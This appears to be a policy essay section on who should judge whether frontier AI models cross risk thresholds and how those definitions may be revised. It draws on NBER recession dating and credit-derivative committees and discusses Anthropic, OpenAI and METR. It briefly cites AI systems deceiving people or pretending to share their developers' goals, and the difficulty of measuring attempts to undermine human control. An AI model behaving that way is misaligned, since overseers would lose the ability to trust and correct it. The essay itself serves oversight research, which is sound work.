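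People may also respond to the harm but not to the AI. After an AI-assisted pandemic, governments might stockpile vaccines and use more AI to look for treatments. When Anthropic reported the 2025 espionage campaign, it argued that the abilities that had helped the hackers also made Claude crucial for defense. These responses could be sensible, but they wouldn't make the next model safer.

A fixed scale is a partial remedy. An attack in 2028 would be graded on the same scale as one in 2025, even if the public had stopped paying attention. Governments could also agree in advance how to respond to each grade. For example, they might require a public inquiry within a month of any event with possible harm of grade 4.

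This still depends on a warning arriving in time, and the first serious AI disaster might be too large to recover from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore proposes a method used by intelligence agencies, whose analysts track signs of an approaching threat, such as an attack, so that they can warn about it before it arrives. Several borderline cases with the same cause could be one such sign, even if none of them counted as a warning shot.

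## Who should decide that a threshold has been crossed?

Even after a capability threshold or a warning shot has been defined, someone has to decide whether a particular case meets the definition. At the leading AI companies, the chief executive usually has the final say, and the company has to pay for the safeguards if the chief executive decides that it does.

### Who decides now

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in-house experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticize the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer is an employee who carries out the policy and also decides what its wording means.

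The two then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust usually just receive the decision. They have to approve it only when Anthropic concedes that the AI industry is creating a high risk and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to that risk. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions and could notice if the decision contradicted the evidence. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

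Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google's framework is vaguer and leaves the decision to the company's governance bodies. The February 2025 version named three internal councils as examples. None of the three companies gives an outside evaluator a vote.

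### When outsiders review the decision

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if it has judged a model to be over its threshold for automated research and the report on that model is heavily redacted. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund criticized the conditions for requiring a review as narrow before the trust had these powers.

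Reviewers need experience testing for dangerous abilities and must know how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Reviewers may publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, except confidential information such as a model's size or cost. Anthropic asks them to state publicly whether the redacted material affects any of their disagreements with the report.

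The weakness of Anthropic's outside review is that reviewers judge a decision the company has already made. The chief executive approves the report before the board receives it, and reviewers receive it within a week of the board. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days, although it says it hopes to have the outside reviews finished before the board's own.

Outsiders have also reviewed reports when the policy did not require it. METR's list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In May 2026, METR concluded in one review that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The verdict was clear and public, but it came more than two months after the report, and Anthropic was free to ignore it.

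### What a determination can cost

When NBER's committee of economists announces a recession, no payment or law takes effect automatically. Politicians may use the announcement, but nobody has to act on it, so few people have a reason to pressure the committee.

Finding that an AI model has crossed a threshold can delay a product. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches its High threshold until it has adequate safeguards. Anthropic has dropped its general pledge to pause, but it still promises to delay development in some circumstances. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model over the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. Because such a finding could cost a company months of sales, the company has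 a motive to dispute or withhold the evidence, a kind of pressure that NBER's procedures have never had to withstand.

### A committee whose rulings move money

A closer parallel from finance is the credit default swap, a contract that works much like insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a particular company or government defaults on its debts. Defaults can be hard to recognize, because a borrower in trouble may persuade its lenders to wait longer or accept less instead of failing to pay. Somebody has to decide whether such an agreement is a "credit event", the term for anything that triggers the payout.

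The NZ Herald traces the present system to the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted the market overhauled quickly. Executives from the largest dealers and investment firms met at the headquarters of Goldman Sachs and worked out a plan that gave them the power to decide. The resulting Determinations Committees' rulings bind the whole market.

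O'Malia (2025), chief executive of the contracts' trade association, ISDA, explains in *Strengthening DC Governance* that the market needs a single answer because much of the trading goes through clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers. If two contracts on the same company could get different rulings, a clearing house might have to pay one trader without collecting from another.

Each committee has 15 voting firms (ISDA 2016). Ten are dealers, which sell swaps to customers and buy them back, and five are investors. Three more firms advise without voting, and clearing houses observe. ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023) rank dealers by how much they trade, so seats go first to the firms that know the market best and often have the most money at stake. Dealers can lose their eligibility if they skip the auctions that set payouts.

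A ruling on a credit event needs 80 percent of the votes, or 12 out of 15, according to ISDA (2012). The ten dealers therefore need at least two investors to reach a ruling, and any four members can block one. A blocked vote sends the question to a panel of three outsiders, which happened only twice in the committees' first six years.

The system's obvious flaw is that the firms ruling on the contracts also trade them. GlobalCapital's *Do Credit Event Decisions Need Conflict Of Interest Guidelines?*, an article from the committees' early years, reported that ISDA had no explicit language on conflicts of interest. ISDA's spokesman pointed instead to the public votes and the large majority required. The votes are public, and the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* from 2020 lists each firm's vote by name.

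These safeguards work partly because the members' interests conflict with each other. When a buyer gains from a yes decision, a seller loses the same amount, and the committee may include both. On a committee of AI developers, all the members might want thresholds to be hard to cross, and the people harmed by a missed crossing would have no seat. If that committee copied the voting rule, any four of its 15 developers could block a finding.

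### Greece in 2012 and Ardagh in 2025

In February 2012, Greece asked its private lenders to exchange their bonds for new ones with less than half the face value. Many people considered this plainly a default. On March 1, the committee for Europe ruled unanimously that no credit event had occurred yet, because it had seen no agreement that bound all the lenders. On March 9, Greece used a new law to impose the exchange on lenders who had refused it, and the committee ruled unanimously the same day that this was a credit event. An auction ten days later valued Greek bonds at 21.5 percent of their face value, so sellers of swaps owed the other 78.5 percent, about $2.5 billion in total.

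The committee could act within hours because the definition depended on a public legal act. It could also change its answer later, since its "not yet" on March 1 covered only the evidence so far. AI thresholds rarely depend on anything as visible as a legal act. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra for weeks before moving from "cannot rule out" to "meets".

A case from 2025 is closer to the AI problem because the dispute was about a date. Lenders to Ardagh, a packaging company, had agreed by September 29 to exchange debt for shares, but the deal depended on several conditions and did not take effect until November 12. The committee split over whether a credit event had occurred before that day and, as Jones Day's *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) explains, sent the question to outside reviewers for the first time in almost a decade. On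 December 15, the reviewers unanimously sided with the committee's minority. They held that an agreement could bind all the lenders before it took effect, and that the nature of the remaining conditions did not matter. By one estimate, the decision affected 1,100 contracts with a face value of more than $3.5 billion. Jones Day represented the winning side, so its account may favor that side.

The question in the Ardagh case was whether something that had not fully happened yet was enough. Anthropic had to decide a similar question about the words "observe or expect" in its threshold. Three people without a vote on the committee settled the Ardagh question after hearing advocates for the minority, but their answer came 11 weeks after the event. That delay is tolerable when the only consequence is a payment between traders, whereas an AI company could release several models in that time.

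The committees are also still changing. Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) reports that most traders who responded to a consultation supported reforms meant to reduce conflicts and make the process more efficient. In July 2025, the committees voted to create a separate governance committee. Under the draft in ISDA's *DC Governance Committee Charter Public Consultation*, this committee could amend the rules but would stay out of individual rulings. The same separation would suit AI thresholds, because a body that can change a definition during a case can choose the outcome.

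### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Its contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, gave Microsoft various rights until OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's own board would decide when that happened. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This requirement lasted a few months, and a great deal of money depended on the panel's decision.

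OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel, how the companies would choose them, or what test the panel would apply.

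OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that the threshold had been crossed, so the panel was a check against false alarms. It could only confirm or reject a declaration that OpenAI had already made. A panel with the same powers would be useless for a safety threshold, because the company usually gains when no crossing is declared and could avoid review by declaring nothing. Anthropic's rule for mandatory outside review has this weakness.

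In April 2026, the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would instead continue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technology's progress. That removed the panel's main purpose before it had ruled on anything. A date is much easier to verify than AGI, and with billions of dollars at stake, the two companies may well have preferred it for that reason. A safety commitment can't substitute a fixed date in the same way, because the danger could arrive before then.

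### Four ways to assign the decision

The table compares four possible designs. The ratings are judgments based on the cases above and on how companies have applied their thresholds so far.

| | Company | Independent committee | Government body | Formula, with a committee for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Highest | High, from a small pool | Uneven; strongest on weapons and spying | Needed to write the formula and judge exceptions |
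| Private data | Complete | What the company agrees to share | What the law can compel | A few agreed figures |
| Conflict of interest | Severe | Moderate | Political | Low once the formula is fixed |
| Speed | Days | Weeks | Often months | Immediate, except for exceptions |
| Legitimacy | Low | Medium | Highest in its own country | Depends on who wrote the formula |

The best argument for letting the company decide is that nobody else could have acted as quickly as OpenAI did in August 2026, when it tightened its controls on Astra after a few days of internal tests. The company also knows which results its staff trust. Saying that a threshold has been crossed is usually against the company's interests, so outsiders have little reason to doubt it, except perhaps when the company wants to impress investors. They should be more suspicious when the company says that a threshold has not been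 crossed. It would make sense to let a company's yes take effect at once and to require somebody else to confirm its no.

An independent committee could make this decision without any new law. Credit traders set up such a committee in response to a crisis, and it has ruled against the interests of some of its own members. AI companies have taken a few steps in this direction. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team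 has six members, and the company cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

Such a team may not be able to restrain a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. The last objection is the strongest, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot make its supervisor leave. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which can pay for more staff but cannot give it legal powers.

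A government body could have the power to demand records, punish a company for hiding them, and use secret intelligence about who might misuse a model. It could also claim to act for the people who would be harmed if a crossed threshold were missed. Anthropic concedes in its own policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further by proposing legislation that would include auditing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Someone would have to determine when such a limit had been reached.

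The main risk is that a government's political motives could distort its ruling. It may want its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, or may dislike a particular company. One country's decision also doesn't bind developers elsewhere. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonize their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

A company can accept a fixed formula before it knows whom the formula will hurt. A formula is also fast and hard to influence by lobbying. A committee could be added to review only exceptions, such as the Sahm rule's false alarm in 2024, which the rule's own inventor had good reason to doubt. But there are almost no agreed crossings on which to test an AI formula, so the committee would probably spend most of the next few years on exceptions. The design would then work much like an ordinary committee, with the formula supplying a good agenda.

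A mixture of these seems better than any one alone. The company would take early precautions on its own authority. Any case that met a formula such as the five-indicator rule would have to go to an independent committee, even if nobody raised it. The law would guarantee the committee's access to evidence. No company or government has adopted this arrangement, and it would still depend on finding enough qualified people who don't work for the companies.

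### Working rules for a committee

Recusal is difficult because few people are qualified. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's conditions for reviewers cover relatives, partners and housemates but not friends. A strict rule about friendship might disqualify most of the experts, so a committee could instead exclude anyone with financial, family or recent employment ties and publish all other ties.

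If four members of a 15-member committee recuse themselves and a ruling still needs 12 votes, the remaining 11 can't issue one. The rule should instead require 80 percent of the members eligible to vote, which is nine in this case.

A committee's published reasons matter more for AI thresholds than for recessions because the methods for assessing AI are immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. If a committee published only a yes or no, nobody could learn from its rulings or apply them consistently to the next model. The committee should state which evidence was decisive and which parts of the evidence remain secret. METR did something like this in November, when it described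 the kinds of evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

The record should also include dissents, with the dissenters' names. The reviewers in the Ardagh case were able to adopt a minority's position because the minority had set out its argument. Naming members would discourage them from voting in favor of their friends' employers, but it could also expose them to pressure, and a government body that relied on secret intelligence might have to withhold some names.

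The committee could meet and publish a ruling every quarter, even when nothing had changed. If it met only when somebody suspected a crossing, news of a meeting would alarm customers and investors, and members might hesitate to call one. It could also hold an emergency meeting within a week if the formula triggered an alert or the company raised one. Employees and outside evaluators should also be able to submit questions to the committee, much as traders can ask the credit committees to rule.

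If the committee delays a ruling because evidence is missing, the model stays in use, which has the same practical effect as ruling that the threshold has not been crossed. As in the five-indicator rule, the committee should treat withheld evidence as unfavorable. If a trial is merely late, the committee could extend the temporary precautions to a fixed date and then rule on the evidence it has. A deadlocked vote should go to outside reviewers, with the precautions in force until they answer.

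The rule on who bears the burden of proof may decide more cases than any other. In October 2024, Anthropic took on that burden by requiring itself to make an affirmative case that its models were far enough from each threshold, reasoning that a fixed list of tests could miss new risks. But a company can almost never prove that a model lacks an ability, so under a strict version of this rule every strong model would eventually count as having crossed a threshold, including some that had not.

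The burden of proof could instead depend on whether the formula has raised an alert. Before an alert, anyone who claims that a model has crossed the threshold would have to show it. After an alert, the company would have to show that a crossing was unlikely. If it failed, the committee would declare a crossing "not ruled out", the standard OpenAI applied to Astra in August, and the less expensive safeguards would apply. The committee would need positive evidence to find that the model *had* crossed, and that finding would trigger the remaining safeguards.

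## What may be revised afterwards, and what should stay fixed?

A year after ruling on a threshold, a committee will know more, and it might correct the data behind its ruling, the date it announced, or the definition it applied. Economists routinely correct data. The committee should rarely change an announced date, and never without an explanation. Changing the definition is the most dangerous, because a company could redefine a threshold whenever its models came near it, and so never have to do what it promised to do once they crossed it.

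### A recession signal that disappeared

The US government publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after a quarter ends, when many of the underlying figures have not arrived. Statisticians replace the estimate as better surveys and tax records come in. A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given day, before later corrections. Here are three vintages of US GDP growth for the first half of 2022, in percent at an annual rate:

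| Vintage | January–March 2022 | April–June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| September 2023 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| September 2024 | −1.0 | +0.3 |

Anyone who applied the two-quarter rule in July 2022 would have declared a recession. The GDP estimates published in 2023 would have seemed to confirm it, but those published in 2024 showed a small rise in the second quarter of 2022, so the rule was no longer met. NBER's committee had not declared a recession. It considers several measures, and employers were adding hundreds of thousands of jobs a month at the time.

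Researchers still need the earlier versions of revised data. Someone who tested the two-quarter rule on the figures as revised in 2024 would conclude that it correctly gave no signal in 2022, although it gave a false alarm at the time. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of superseded figures.

### New measurements of old models

AI test results have vintages too. In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon with version 1.1. The new version added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones, and re-estimated the horizons of earlier models. Horizons fell for some older models and rose for some newer ones, which made the recent trend steeper although no model had changed.

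In an invented example, an early model has a horizon of 30 minutes, and a model released 14 months later has a horizon of 120 minutes. That is two doublings, or one every seven months. When both are retested on a new set of tasks, the early model has a horizon of 20 minutes and the later one 160. That is three doublings in the same 14 months, or one every 4.7 months.

METR's original doubling time of seven months covered six years, while the three to four months it estimated in version 1.1 was for recent models, so remeasurement explains only part of the difference. METR had already suggested in 2025 that progress since 2024 might be faster, but it based this on only six models.

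Revising the tests matters most for a threshold that depends on the pace of progress, because it can change both the measured recent pace and the baseline. A company might cross the threshold, or drop back below it, because somebody replaced a set of test questions. The company should therefore report the pace on both the old and new tests as long as the old tests still work.

To re-examine a past decision, evaluators need more than the published score. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its recent tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much. Checking this would mean running the same models again with those techniques, which requires the weights, the test code and the original settings. Saved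 answers would let an evaluator regrade the tests, which final scores alone would not, but they would not show what the models would have done with better prompting.

Outside evaluators also need access to old models, since companies eventually stop offering them. Storing a dangerous model for years creates a security risk, so it may make sense to keep working copies only of models that came close to a threshold.

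### Correcting a past decision

NBER's committee has never changed a date it announced, though it says it would "if we concluded that the date previously chosen was incorrect". NBER did revise some dates before the committee existed, probably because it had set many of them in a hurry and from poor data. Changing a date was also easier then, because NBER made no formal announcements before 1978 and so had none to retract.

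Stable dates let researchers compare studies from different decades, but if nobody ever corrects the dates, any errors in the first judgment remain. Lists of banking crises change more freely. For example, Laeven and Valencia added eight crises from 2014 to 2016 only in their latest edition.

AI companies will probably have to correct more decisions than NBER has, because their methods are newer and they cannot wait a year before deciding. Anthropic has already corrected one. In February 2026 it rated the risk from its models as very low. It later discovered that its biological weapons filters had been off on platforms where contractors chatted with its models, which the February report had not considered as a source of risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now rates the February risk as low instead of very low. The company thought that the gap itself was very unlikely to have caused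 harm, but that finding it made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

METR set a good example of how to handle revisions when it updated its review of Anthropic's February argument about automated research. It published both the original and the updated review, each with an appendix that explains the differences.

A record of threshold decisions could work the same way. The entry for Anthropic's November 2026 determination, which relied on expected future models, would always list November 10 as the decision date. If a later study concluded that the company had crossed the threshold in July, which METR already finds plausible, the entry would also list July as the retrospective crossing date, with the reasons for it, so readers could see the delay. Withdrawing the determination should require stronger evidence than changing the crossing date, because withdrawal could end protections.

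### Four definitions of automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one required one year of progress, observed or projected, to equal two average years from 2018 to early 2024.

Anthropic measured progress by effective computing power, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in how well developers use it. It estimated that each year computing grew 4.2-fold, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year. Two years of progress in one year would therefore be a 35 × 35 increase, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

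The wording has changed three times since then:

| Version | Takes effect | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Automating an entry-level researcher (lower threshold), or two average years of 2018–2024 progress in one (higher threshold) |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or progress is double what it would be without AI's help, plausibly because of automation |
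| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest extended pace without AI, and further acceleration must be likely, not just possible |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the reference to an entry-level researcher. Thirty-seven days later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that the remaining wording meant doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic explained that readers could also have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much easier target.

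That version also replaced the historical baseline with an estimate of how fast progress would be without AI. A fixed 2018–2024 baseline might have produced a false alarm in 2025, because progress had already sped up around when reasoning models appeared. But the new baseline is harder for outsiders to check, since they have to trust somebody's estimate instead of looking up past progress.

The July change can reverse a judgment about whether the threshold has been met. If research gets harder and AI does just enough to keep the pace steady, progress could be twice as fast as it would be without AI. That could meet the first part of the April definition, but not the July one. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI makes AI research faster and faster, whereas a steady pace might simply continue. It admitted that the threshold "has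 proven difficult to operationalize".

### Novel weapons

The 2025 threshold for advanced weapons covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear programs run by states with moderate resources. In biology, it meant raising a team with the skills of new PhDs close to the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

In version 3.0 the threshold covered only chemical and biological weapons, but it applied to any dangerous group instead of just states. The May 2026 revision made the threshold harder to meet by requiring a model to substitute for scarce experts, but also easier, because the damage now has to be comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19 instead of far beyond it. The revision also partly restored the 2025 idea of giving a less expert team the abilities of a top one.

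Another change, which has attracted less notice, made the definition less exact. In version 2.2, Anthropic specified that it would compare help with known weapons to what was available online in 2023, assuming an attacker with funding and up to a year. It later dropped that baseline.

### Correction or retreat?

There is a good case that Anthropic was fixing bad definitions. The February wording for AI research was ambiguous, and the old weapons wording, read literally, covered models that merely made scientists more productive. Anthropic also lowered the amount of damage required for the weapons threshold, which a company trying only to avoid that threshold would have had no reason to do. It declared the research threshold met in November under the most demanding wording it had used since February. It also publishes its reasons and, for most versions, a "redline" that marks every change,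 although its website listed none in May 2026 for version 3.0, the most extensive rewrite.

The timing supports a less charitable interpretation. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. Version 2.2 required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold. Version 3.0 took effect on the day that staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, and version 3.1 came out days before Anthropic announced that model. Anthropic introduced the new weapons wording shortly before the close decision on Mythos 5, and the July wording one week before the date that the August risk report covers.

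There was a precedent in 2024, when Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a numerical safety buffer after finding that some of its tests were not designed to establish one. Anthropic disclosed both lapses and argued that rushing tests made them worse.

Timing alone can't settle the question, because people discover a definition's flaws when they apply it to a hard case. The consequences of removing the entry-level threshold are more informative. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The company published a report on much the same subject on February 10, so removing the threshold probably saved it little work. But the public lost a milestone, because Anthropic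 no longer has to determine when its models can do a junior researcher's job.

For the higher thresholds, however, Anthropic weakened the required safeguards. In 2025, it said that the threshold for accelerated research would require at least security against theft by states. In version 3.0 of its policy, it changed that requirement to a recommendation for the industry. This weakened the commitment more than any of the changes to the threshold definitions did.

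### Promises nobody made

One way to resist moving thresholds is to imagine what people would have promised earlier. Under a proposal for "retroactive" if-then commitments, companies would act as if they had made such promises a few years ago. In 2020, for example, somebody might have promised to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. According to the proposal, models have now done, or nearly done, the things such a promise would have listed, so companies should pause at least until AI safety researchers agree on the right protections and the companies have put them in place.

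The proposal is a useful test of whether people have simply become used to behavior that once would have alarmed them. But its author knows what AI systems later did and can choose conditions that they have met. Someone else could imagine a 2020 promise that no model has come close to triggering. The proposal's own promise is also vague about whether deception in a test designed to provoke it would count, and whether the model must be capable enough to do harm.

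The proposal's "then" clause is also weak, because researchers disagree about which protections are necessary, and a pause that lasts until they agree might never end. The proposal also treats a near miss almost like a crossing, because it holds that developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous. That is a reasonable argument for precautions, but it would make the exact wording of any threshold nearly irrelevant.

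Companies' past promises are a better basis for comparison because they were made without hindsight. Evaluators could apply Anthropic's 2025 thresholds to its 2026 models and publish the results, even though those thresholds no longer bind the company.

### A protocol for changing a definition

The following rules are a suggestion based on these cases, and no company has adopted them:

1. *Freeze the definition for a year.* During that time, the company may fix unclear wording or make a threshold easier to meet, which protects the public sooner. Changes that make it harder to meet have to wait.
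2. *Apply both versions.* After a change, the company judges its models under the old and new wording for another year and publishes both results. If only the old wording shows a crossing, the old protections stay in force until the year ends.
3. *Re-run past cases.* The company applies the new wording to every earlier model that came close to the threshold. A change that alters any past result is a new definition, even if the company calls it a clarification.
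4. *Log every change.* Each entry gives the old and new wording, the reason, and the results that changed.

Anthropic already does part of this. It keeps a changelog, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on each of the two thresholds the company had updated. But a new version of its policy can take effect the day the company publishes it, after the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

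A freeze could force a company to keep expensive protections for a year because of a badly worded threshold. An exception for urgent cases would help, if an independent committee had to approve it. The committee should also examine ordinary changes, because re-running past cases will not catch every weakening of a threshold. A company that knows what its next model can do could choose wording that changes no past results but excludes that model.

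For the May 2026 change to the novel-weapons threshold, the log entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old wording | Significantly helps dangerous groups; damage far beyond COVID-19 |
| New wording | Substitutes for scarce experts; damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Reason | Read literally, the old wording covered general gains in productivity |
| Direction | Harder to meet on the kind of help, easier on the scale of damage |
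| Past results affected | Mythos Preview, April 2026: arguably crossed under the old wording, not crossed under the new |
| Old wording applies until | May 2027 |

Because this change makes the threshold harder to meet in one respect, it would have needed the committee's approval to take effect before the freeze ended. Anthropic would then have had to judge its models under both wordings in August, and would probably have reported a crossing under the old one. Honoring the old wording would have been a modest burden, since Anthropic's plan for that threshold was mainly to extend its existing safeguards to more uses of its models.
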